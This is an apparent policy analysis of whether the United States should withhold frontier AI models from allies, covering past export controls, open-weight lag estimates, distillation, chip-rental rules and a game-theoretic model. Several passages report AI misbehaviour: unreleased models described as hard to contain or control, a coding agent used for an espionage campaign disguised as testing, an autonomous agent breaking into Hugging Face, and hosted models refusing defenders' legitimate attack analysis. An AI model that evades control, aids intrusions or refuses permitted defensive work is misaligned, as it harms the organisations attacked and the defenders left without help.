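Urenco's timeline dates its first delivery, from pilot plants, to 1975 and its first commercial-scale demonstration plants to 1977. Eurodif's plant opened in 1979 and came to supply the equivalent of a quarter of world demand, according to *Georges Besse Uranium Enrichment Plant Shuts Down For Good* (Dalton, 2012). Each company took about seven years from its founding to reach large-scale production.

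By 1983 the American share of the uranium enrichment market outside the communist countries had fallen to 60%. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth expected the United States to supply less than 35% of foreign demand within ten years. Montange reports that customers cancelled 20 American contracts after 1979, 18 of them involving West German, Spanish, Swedish or Swiss interests. The German business went to Urenco, which West Germany partly owned, and most of the Spanish business went to Eurodif, which Spain partly owned. At the end of 2012 Urenco held nearly 30% of the world market, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

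Distrust was only one cause of this decline. The 1973 oil embargo had made European governments anxious about all imported energy. The American plants were old, and electricity made up about 85% of their costs. Urenco's centrifuges needed about a twentieth as much power. In 1983 the United States charged $140 for a unit of enrichment that foreign suppliers sold for $100 to $120. The US government later privatised enrichment, a decision that Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* criticises.

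By the end of the 1980s, though, the Europeans were charging their own customers more than the Americans charged. GAO (1989), a report by Congress's auditing agency, found that Urenco charged its partners $178 a unit and Eurodif $193, when the American price had fallen to $117. Enrichment made up less than 5% of an American household's electricity bill in 1982, so a premium of 50% to 65% might add 2% or 3% to a bill. A utility would lose far more if its reactor stood idle for lack of fuel. The partners had also already paid for the plants and had to keep them running, so the prices do not prove that they would have made the same choice again.

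Neff and Jacoby use "sovereign risk" for the danger that a supplier's government will change the terms of trade, and they observe that no contract between companies can remove it. In their time, its effects were slow to arrive because most of the large nuclear countries held enough fuel to run for several years after losing their enrichment supplier. A European government in 1974 could therefore spend years building an enrichment plant without facing power cuts.

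### Satellites after 1999

In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. Congress had ordered the change after two American manufacturers allegedly helped China find out why its rockets had failed. The rules also covered sales to allies, who usually faced delay and paperwork rather than refusal.

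American companies led the market, but European ones already sold comparable satellites. When the gap is this small, the calculation predicts that customers will leave, and at first the industry reported that they did. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (December 2000) cited a trade group's figures, which showed the American share falling from 75% to 45% in under two years. The Space Review reports a fall from 83% to 50%. The most frequently quoted figures, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), are 63% in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05.

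In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, one with no American parts that needed an export licence. The first flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005, six years after the rules changed.

The American share then recovered nearly to its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, its highest yet, while the strict rules still applied (Hoffner, 2020, *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*). *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (Via Satellite, 2011) had quoted William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, calling the lost share "permanently lost".

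Hoffner explains why the early figures were misleading. They record a satellite's revenue in the year it was launched, usually at least three years after it was ordered. Many of the satellites counted in 1996–98 were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when an earlier version of the strict rules applied. The 1996–98 figures also include part of the launch of Iridium, an American network of 88 satellites, which probably raised the American share. The dot-com crash and a recession followed, during which another American company, Teledesic, cancelled its plans for a large satellite network.

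The ITAR-free satellite line did not last either. Thales Alenia Space, which took over Alcatel's business, had dropped it by 2013. A State Department investigation found that the line's most profitable model had always contained American parts that required an export license.

Hoffner's evidence is strong against the claim that the rules drove American companies out of the market, but it does not show that the rules were harmless. The American share might have risen higher without them. The evidence also covers only finished satellites, not their parts. An industry figure quoted in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) said that foreign companies had learned to make their own radios and star trackers, the sensors that measure which way a satellite is pointing, and would not have bothered without the rules.

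In the government's 2007 survey, American companies estimated that they lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, about 17% of all their foreign sales. The respondents wanted looser rules, so the true figure may be lower. The Space Review reports that no Chinese operator chose a satellite subject to the American rules after 1999. Chinese operators had the most reason to expect refusal, and the calculation predicts that a customer will switch when the risk of being cut off is high and a substitute is almost as good.

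### GPS and Galileo

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though it never lost access to GPS, which was free and far ahead of anything Europe had. But the US military controlled GPS and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a practice called selective availability.

To reassure its allies, the United States promised in 1996, under President Clinton, to end selective availability by 2006, and the military switched it off in 2000. American officials also argued that a modernised GPS would make Galileo unnecessary. According to CSIS (2004), a Washington think tank, the modernisation was too slow and uncertain for anyone to believe them. The EU approved Galileo in 2002, and it began to offer services in December 2016, 21 years after GPS had become fully operational.

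Fear of a GPS shutdown was one of several motives for building Galileo. SpaceNews reports that American officials called a shutdown inconceivable, and suggests that the European Commission kept raising the threat partly because Galileo's finances were shaky. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* compares the decision to build the system to the decisions behind the Ariane rocket and the aircraft maker Airbus, which Europe also backed to build up its industry.

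Market shares mean little here because GPS and Galileo signals are both free and most new phones use them together. European taxpayers funded Galileo as a backup. The two systems are now close in quality, but users have no reason to leave GPS when receiving both signals costs them almost nothing. Galileo is the clearest of these cases in which fear alone led a customer to build an alternative. It also took the longest, perhaps because nothing had gone wrong to make the project urgent.

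### Chip controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to deny China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Although China is a rival, not an ally, people who oppose restricting allies cite this case more than any other, usually to argue that a restricted customer learns to manage without the supplier.

Ron Wright, co-founder of a trade group for AI companies, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that US export controls on chips sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Huawei is improving its chips quickly, and Chinese developers have learned to build good models with less computing power. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, warned within months of the first controls that they would waste American leverage. It preferred to keep China dependent on chips that Washington could cut off later.

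AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that the controls severely held back Chinese chipmaking. From 2018, Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019. The article argues that with enough of these machines, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC.

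Commerce Secretary Lutnick said Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China had legally imported about a million from Nvidia in 2024, and Huawei had obtained more than two million from TSMC through a shell company. AI Frontiers concedes that Chinese AI models were hardly set back and roughly matched American ones on benchmarks in mid-2025. Chinese companies may have had more trouble finding enough chips to serve their users.

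The two sides are partly answering different questions. Wright describes how hard China is trying, while AI Frontiers estimates how much it could have produced without the controls. China could have tried harder and still produced less. The evidence up to 2025 favours AI Frontiers on chip production, but its estimate for SMIC is a guess about what would have happened without the controls. Huawei's output may also have grown a lot since then. The controls did not create China's wish for its own chips, since Beijing had made self-sufficiency an official goal by 2015.

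If AI Frontiers is right, the controls slowed China mainly because they covered chipmaking machines, which very few companies can make. Denying only the chips would have given China the same reason to build its own and left it able to buy the machines to do so. Chinese companies still wanted American chips in 2025 because domestic factories could not make enough, so the ban on machines preserved some of the dependence that CNAS feared losing.

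An ally that loses access to a hosted model is in a very different position from SMIC. It can download open weights, hire engineers and, in most cases, still buy American chips. Withholding the model gives the ally a reason to find a substitute but takes away little of what it needs to find one.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI models go out of date much faster than satellites, which can work for 15 years, or enrichment plants, which run for decades. On the marketplace OpenRouter, most use goes to models less than three months old. A government that wants an independent AI supplier therefore has to keep paying for new models, whereas Europe could build Galileo and then maintain it. Because models go out of date so quickly, the leader also gets frequent chances to win customers back. By contrast, when the United States reopened its enrichment order books in 1978, European governments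 already had their own plants to keep in use.

Switching is also easier. Fuel made for one reactor generally doesn't fit another, while a developer on a marketplace can change AI models by editing a line or two of code. Wright argues that AI customers become hard to move once developers have built tools around a supplier and governments have written it into their purchasing. That is plausible for a bank that must test and document every change, but he offers no measurements. The difficulty must vary enormously between a start-up and a ministry.

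Lower switching costs can lead customers to hedge rather than leave, because they also make hedging less expensive. Suppose the small-gap customer, with g at 2 and the risk at 10%, faces a cost of 0.5 to keep a substitute ready and another 0.5 to switch to it. Hedging is then worth 1.3 and leaving −0.5, so the customer stays with the leader and keeps a fallback. At these costs, hedging becomes worthwhile before the risk reaches 1%. This is consistent with Siemens and Renault running American, European and Chinese models side by side in June 2026.

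For routine work, a cheap substitute may be better value than the leading model. In that case g is negative, and a customer with low switching costs will leave even if there is no risk of being cut off. Unlike a utility buying a reactor, an AI customer can make this choice separately for each task.

The third difference is that customers can download substitutes. Britain needed six years to build a bomb, and Urenco and Eurodif took about seven to produce at scale. A company that loses access to a hosted model can have an open-weight one running within days if it has the chips or can rent them.

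Like a utility's fuel stock, a downloaded model also lets a customer keep operating after a cutoff. It never runs out, but it falls further behind newer models every month.

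## How large the lead is, and how access narrows it

In early December 2026, the best model that anyone could download was Chinese, and it was about three months behind the best model on public sale, which was American. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they have not released, so the full American lead is probably longer, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

### Months behind and points behind

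The time lag is how many months a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's models are at a given moment. The gap can grow while the lag stays the same. Suppose the leader and the follower both double the length of task their models can complete every four months, and the follower is four months behind. At first the leader's models handle two-hour tasks and the follower's handle one-hour tasks. A year later the leader's handle 16-hour tasks and the follower's handle eight-hour tasks. The follower is still four months behind, but the difference in how much work customers can hand over at a time has grown from one hour to a full working day.

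A customer choosing a supplier cares mostly about the gap, but a government that fears what a rival will do with a new ability may care more about the lag, because the lag is how long it has to prepare.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the lag. It uses the Progress Index, a common scale on which the testing company Artificial Analysis scores old and new models. For each open-weight model, Raschka measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

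On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The open-weight lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew daily because no better open-weight model appeared.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, at its June launch. An ally that wants a model no government can switch off can choose an American one, but it would be about three months further behind than with Kimi. Raschka gives no score for Mistral Large 4, but Kimi led all open-weight models, so Mistral's best model must have been at least three months behind on this index.

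Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months and 8 points. The gap in points can jump when a new closed model is released, while the gap in time grows day by day. In April, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was then about 6 points ahead of Kimi. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to almost 8 points, while Kimi's lag in time grew by only three days. These scores are uncertain, and Epoch's ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to 167) overlap.

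The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret ones are probably the fairer test. If the same is true of the newer models, three months is too short an estimate of the lead.

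The lag is also longer in cybersecurity, the subject of the June order. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, is 6 to 7 months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

A trend is hard to find in these figures. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a page that tracks 324 open models, puts DeepSeek's V3 nearly ten months behind in December 2024 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about three and a half months behind in June 2026. Most of that change came just a month after V3, when DeepSeek released R1, which Raschka puts 130 days behind.

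Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that the lag will grow. It uses data from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, and finds open models about 4.4 months behind. It also finds that closed models double their task length every 3.9 months and open models every 5.5 months. If those rates lasted another year, open models would then need about nine months to reach the level closed models had at that point. So far there is little sign that the lag is growing. On Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

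Mozilla's and Raschka's estimates differ partly because they calculate the lag differently. Raschka measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. At Mozilla's rates, open models need 4.4 months to make the progress that closed models made in about three. Looking back therefore gives a shorter lag than looking ahead whenever the leader is improving faster than the follower.

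### Models the companies have not released

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Its sources, more than two dozen people who know about the internal debates, said the companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and that the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

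Some results from these models are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. This is strong evidence of a large capability gap in mathematics, but nobody can use it to measure the lead in months. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, and it is unknown how they compare with the American ones.

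Staff at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. OpenAI says its new safety requirements could slow its releases. If public American models improved more slowly while Chinese developers kept their pace, Raschka's figure for the Chinese lag would shrink, and might reach zero, even if the real American lead was growing. Foreign customers would see two suppliers with similar products and have less reason to stay with the American one. A government that used the same figures to measure national strength would badly underestimate the American lead.

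Developers already withhold unreleased models from everyone, including Americans, without any export order. Followers cannot query these models, so they cannot train on their answers. The debate over whether foreign access helps followers is therefore about released models, which are less capable than the unreleased ones.

### What distillation copies

A follower can gain from access most directly through distillation, in which it trains its own model on a strong model's answers. If those answers include worked steps, the follower's model can learn some of the method as well as the result.

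Distillation does not give the follower the strong model's weights, design or training methods, or any skills its questions did not cover. The follower still needs computing power to train and run its own model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

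Distillation can require little data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The Shanghai researchers warned that a developer who relies too much on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

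American companies say that Chinese developers now distill their models on a huge scale. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September 2026 Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. The Taiwanese site Yam News reports that Anthropic counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges in total and also named Alibaba and Z.ai. In July, Moonshot had denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited improvements in the model's design.

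Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict using their models to train competitors. Some distillation serves the purposes US officials say they fear most. An earlier Reuters review, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found Chinese military researchers training systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

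Sources disagree about how much distillation has shortened the lag. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them offered a measurement.

The best evidence is a delay at Z.ai after OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, which would make the delay about a month, only partly due to the safeguards. GLM-5.5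 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai released in its place, and projects that large often run late for ordinary reasons.

Moonshot also slowed down, but Constantin reports that it began distilling Google's and Meta's latest models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use. A restriction on one or two companies, like the June order, would still leave a developer like Moonshot with strong American models to distill.

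### Research help and knowing what is possible

A follower can also use a hosted model to write training code, design experiments and find faults in its own system. This could become the most valuable kind of access if AI takes over more of AI research. At present, engineers at a laboratory that loses Claude or GPT can keep working with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the frontier. The switch would be inconvenient and might hinder them on the hardest problems.

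Followers learn something even from models they never use. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering did much better at mathematics and programming, but it did not publish the method. DeepSeek published its own version in R1 about four months later. Knowing that the approach worked must have saved other developers a lot of time, since they could stop funding approaches that might lead nowhere. An export order cannot withhold this knowledge unless the company also keeps its results secret. Everybody now knows that an AI model can prove the Riemann hypothesis, although no outsider can use the model that did it.

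### How much runs through allies

OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped serving Chinese companies, so Chinese developers got those millions of answers without being openly accepted as customers. Some of the access may have come through allied countries, but neither company appears to have published a breakdown by country.

Cutting off every allied customer would give a rival fewer places to buy access, but the rival could still get it through American customers. It would also cut off a huge number of users who have never distilled anything. Account-level checks work better against distillation that takes millions of exchanges, because that much traffic is easier to notice. Neither approach would reliably stop a project that needs only 5,000 answers, as the one in Shanghai did.

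An allied laboratory could become a competitor. Mistral could train its models on Claude's answers or use Claude for its own research, and if it published the resulting weights, Chinese developers could download them. Those developers would gain little, since the best Chinese open-weight models are already ahead of Mistral's. Allied developers can also distil from Chinese models, which Washington cannot withhold, as the makers of Portugal's Amália did.

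Allies matter more as a source of rented computing power. Moonshot trains its models largely on rented machines, mostly outside China, and Constantin reports that the company has stepped up efforts to rent capacity in Europe.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese developers need chips whether or not they distil. Some American chips reach China legally. Under a cap that Commerce set in January 2026, a seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it ships to US customers (Federal Register (2026)). Other chips arrive despite the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly a million chips, ten times as many as one of the EU's planned gigafactories is meant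 to hold.

Chinese companies had a third way to use American chips, which was to rent them abroad. The rule of November 19 restricts this by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

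Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 computing operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. The 750 H100s allowed under the threshold, running at 40% of their rated speed, would take roughly seven months to do the same. Moonshot's later models almost certainly needed more computing than K2.5. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run models for customers or train small ones, but not enough to train a new flagship twice a year.

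The rule applies worldwide, so it covers the European data centres that Moonshot is approaching. Washington enforces it mainly through its control over the operator's future supply of chips, which gives a company in Frankfurt or Stockholm a strong reason to comply.

Moonshot has the most to lose from a cutoff of overseas computing. KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Moonshot has since cancelled a $150 million deal for computing power in Indonesia, according to Yam News. People familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

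That would add several months to Moonshot's lag. Suppose each major release arrives three months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3 did, and Moonshot releases nothing in between. With releases every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine before the next model came out, and average six. With yearly releases, it would grow from three months to 15 and average nine. The increase could be larger if the shortage also made each model weaker. In practice, Moonshot releases intermediate versions, such as K3.1 Pro, which keep the lag shorter.

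Other Chinese developers are less exposed, so the lag for China as a whole should grow less than Moonshot's. Z.ai has begun using its own data centre, with Chinese chips, though Reuters' sources said the rule could still delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and rent foreign chips to run finished models.

These are forecasts from people inside companies that want cheaper access to chips, and the deadline for existing contracts has not passed. Some effect on business is already measurable. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud orders delayed or cancelled since the rule. The rule's effect on models will be hard to separate from the effect of the safeguards against distillation, because Washington and the American developers tightened both in the same months, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire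 Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* observes.

### Data, publications and staff

Withholding access can also deprive the leader of feedback and revenue from foreign customers, which help keep it ahead. Customers' corrections and complaints show a developer where its model fails. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed laboratories to dominate in one technical area where they may be able to train directly on user feedback, and argues that only real revenue brings more investment. A developer that lost foreign customers would also know less about how people use its models, especially in languages other than English.

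Developers who are behind can learn from published research without access to the leading models. Chinese developers read American papers and publish many of their own, so American laboratories would also lose if this exchange stopped. Researchers who change employers take unpublished methods with them. The June order affected this second channel only by keeping Anthropic's foreign researchers away from its models. Nobody seems to have estimated how many months either channel takes off the lag.

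Amazon's case suggests that access to the best models does not by itself bring a developer close to the frontier. Amazon is an American company with plenty of chips, it invests in Anthropic, and no export rule kept it from using Claude. Yet on December 3 its Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi. Amazon may have had other aims for Ergo, though, and its contracts may bar it from distilling Claude.

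### How much lag withholding could protect

The three-month lag already reflects whatever Chinese developers have obtained through distillation. Safeguards aimed directly at these developers seem to account for part of a delay of about a month to one Z.ai model. Withholding models from allies would close only the access that runs through allied customers, so the additional delay to a Chinese rival is more likely to be weeks than months. This is a guess based on a single late release. The delay could be longer if Washington restricted every American developer at once and for years, since Moonshot could not then switch from Claude to Gemini.

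Losing overseas computing would probably hurt Moonshot more than that. Washington can restrict that computing while still selling models to allies, whose data centre operators would need to cooperate.

Withholding American models would slow allied laboratories more than Chinese ones, because allied laboratories use the models openly and would lose them at once. But Mistral, the French laboratory, is behind mainly because it has less money and computing power, and it could use Kimi, a Chinese model, for much of the same work. Slowing Mistral also would not lengthen the American lead over China.

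The estimate would change if American companies began selling the models they now keep internal. A rival could learn more from those models than from Fable 5.2, and querying them might close much more than a few weeks of the lag. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding them for safety reasons, so an export order would add almost nothing.

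## The game-theoretic case for withholding

A government that withholds a model from its allies gives up sales, hoping to stay further ahead of a rival. Whether this works depends on how the allies and the rival respond, so the decision is a game in the technical sense, where each player's best move depends on the others' moves.

### The players and their payoffs

The players are a leader such as the United States, an ally, and a rival supplier, here China. The leader decides whether to sell its best model to the ally, and the rival decides whether to sell its own. The ally then chooses among the models on offer, weighing quality, price and the risk of a cutoff. The rival wants revenue and a smaller capability gap. The leader wants revenue and a larger gap, and five quantities describe its choice:

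- R, the revenue from selling to the ally;
- r, the capability the leader gains from research that this revenue pays for;
- l, the part of its lead that the leader loses because access helps the rival catch up;
- d, the capability the rival would gain from customers diverted to it if the leader withheld;
- w, the weight on the capability gap, meaning how much revenue the leader would give up for one more unit of lead.

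The leader does better by selling than by withholding when R + w(r + d − l) is positive. The d is added because selling prevents the rival's gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 10, r is 3 and l is 6. If the lead is small, the ally's customers can do most of their work on the rival's model, so d is 8. A large lead makes the rival's model a poor substitute that attracts little business, so d falls to 1.

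| | Small lead (d = 8) | Large lead (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of selling on the gap, r + d − l | 5 | −2 |
| Total at w = 1 | 15 | 8 |
| Total at w = 10 | 60 | −10 |

With a small lead, selling is the better choice at both weights. Its advantage is larger when the leader cares more about the gap, because customers diverted to the rival would help it more than access does. With a large lead, selling narrows the gap by two units, but the revenue makes up for that until w reaches 5. Withholding is better only when the lead is large and the leader values it very highly.

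### Assumptions that reverse the result

The case for withholding depends heavily on l, which counts only the help that a rival gets through allied customers. Cutting off that help would probably delay Chinese developers by weeks rather than months. In the large-lead example, selling is better at any weight once l falls to 4. With a small lead, l would have to exceed 11 before withholding could be better than selling.

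The low value of d in the large-lead case is also doubtful. A large lead keeps customers loyal only while they can buy from the leader. If the leader sells them nothing, the rival's model may be the best one they can get, even if it is a year behind. Raising d from 1 to 4 makes selling the better choice again. In June 2026 customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, so the order did not test what happens when a leader withdraws everything.

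A leader can also sell an older model and keep the newest one at home. Suppose this brings in 7 of the 10 units of revenue, pays for 2 units of research, reduces the leader's lead by 2 units instead of 6, and still keeps customers away from the rival. With a large lead, the total is 7 + w. At w = 10 that is 17, compared with −10 for selling the newest model and zero for selling nothing. A large lead is therefore a better reason to delay exports than to cut them off entirely. With a small lead, the older model would be no better than the rival's, and customers would have less reason to stay.

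The formula also gives equal weight to the harm from a unit of the rival's progress and the benefit from a unit of the leader's own. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead defines a country's security as its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times the rival's capability. With a coefficient of k, the effect of selling in the large-lead case becomes 3 − 5k, which is negative only if k is above 0.6. A government that wants powerful AI mainly for medicine or economic growth might well have a lower k, in which case it should sell regardless of how much it values capability.

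### Denying capability to a rival

Most people who want to deny AI technology to foreigners have China in mind. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said export controls were important to preserving America's edge. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises this strategy and traces it to 2022. Washington began trying to slow China that year, while American companies pursued artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

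To apply the strategy to allies, the leader must also believe that its rival gets something important through them. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group with access to Mythos would distil it. If such a group can buy access through a company in Seoul or Paris, a ban on Chinese customers alone won't stop it.

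It would have other routes, though. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models each route to a comparable AI (theft, distillation, resold access, a foreign release, independent development) as a yearly rate of success and adds the rates together. For a capable adversary he uses a combined rate of 0.95, which gives an expected wait of 1.05 years. If allied customers accounted for 0.10 of that 0.95, closing this route would lengthen the wait by about six weeks, to 1.18 years. The 0.10 is a guess, and even six weeks may be an overestimate, because in Commey's equations an adversary that loses an easy route puts more effort into the others.

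Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar argument about chips, that people will get around any single point of control. It proposes controlling several layers, possibly including access to running models. The paper was published in April, two months before Commerce tried controlling access to Anthropic's models.

Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that denying access is worth considering when a model could help attack banks or infrastructure. They reject it as a way to stay ahead, citing the chip controls on China, whose effect is disputed. Their point about staff is stronger. They report that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and a long ban would keep those without citizenship or permanent residence from using the best tools. The formula omits that loss, which could easily be larger than l.

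### Attackers and defenders

Some of the harm from access has nothing to do with which country leads. In 2025 Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to run an espionage campaign disguised as defensive security testing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and that the group broke into a few of them. In valuing a sale, the leader would subtract the expected damage from such misuse separately, whatever weight it puts on the gap.

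An attacker without access to the best American models has to use something weaker, and the difference in hacking ability is large. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies compared Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 with leading closed models. On 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. On a simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them. The results are still good evidence that withholding a frontier model can keep a dangerous ability from people who have no other way to get it.

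Withholding a model also denies it to defenders. Commey compares sophisticated adversaries with the many smaller organisations that defend themselves, and assumes that the defenders find substitutes more slowly, at a rate of 0.70 a year. After one year of withholding, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still lack a comparable model and would benefit if the original were released. Withholding thus hurts more defenders than adversaries, although one attack might do more damage than one defender can prevent.

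Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them. In the model, withholding works best against opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find substitutes. An order based on nationality would stop only the foreign ones, since American criminals could keep their accounts.

Restrictions can hinder defenders, as happened that July at the AI company Hugging Face. After an autonomous agent broke into the company, its staff asked hosted commercial models to analyse the attack. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The refusals resulted from the providers' safeguards and had nothing to do with nationality, but a European agency cut off from Mythos would be in much the same position and would probably turn to a similar substitute.

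### Computing power kept at home

A chip serving a customer in Tokyo can't train the next model at the same time. Woodward and Rogoyski describe material shortages of AI chips and memory, so a leader might want to reserve its supply for its own research. In the formula, the research those chips could have supported counts as a further loss from selling. If that research were worth 6 units of capability, the small-lead total at w = 10 would fall from 60 to zero.

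Serving allies reduces the lead only if the developer would otherwise use those chips for research. It might use them to serve more American customers instead, which would do little for the lead. Revenue from Tokyo also pays for new chips, though they take time to arrive. And a company that is short of computing power can raise its prices or limit use without a government order, and without telling allies that they come last.

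### Leverage over dependent customers

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) after Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) summarises his argument that concentrating trade on one large partner makes a country dependent on that partner and open to political pressure. The paper also discusses the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who in 2019 described how governments "weaponize" networks that everyone relies on, such as payment systems.

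The threat of withholding can work on allies. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withhold financial support while the pound was under attack, and Britain withdrew its troops from the canal. In AI, Clayton and colleagues point to the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which aimed to use American exports as leverage for concessions, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis.

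They also give a formula for how much a threat to stop selling can hurt. Let Ω be the share of the target's spending that goes to goods the leader can cut off, and let σ, which must be above 1, measure how easily the target can replace one good with another. The loss is proportional to log(1/(1 − Ω))/(σ − 1). If Ω falls from 95% to 85%, the possible loss shrinks by more than a third. A ten-point fall from 50% to 40% reduces the loss by only a sixth as much in absolute terms.

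On Vercel's gateway, four American developers received 95% of spending on AI models in June 2026. If allied customers spend similarly, American leverage in this market is close to its maximum and would fall quickly as an alternative grew. A supplier with a tenth of the market could give European governments a lot of protection, even if its models never matched the best American one.

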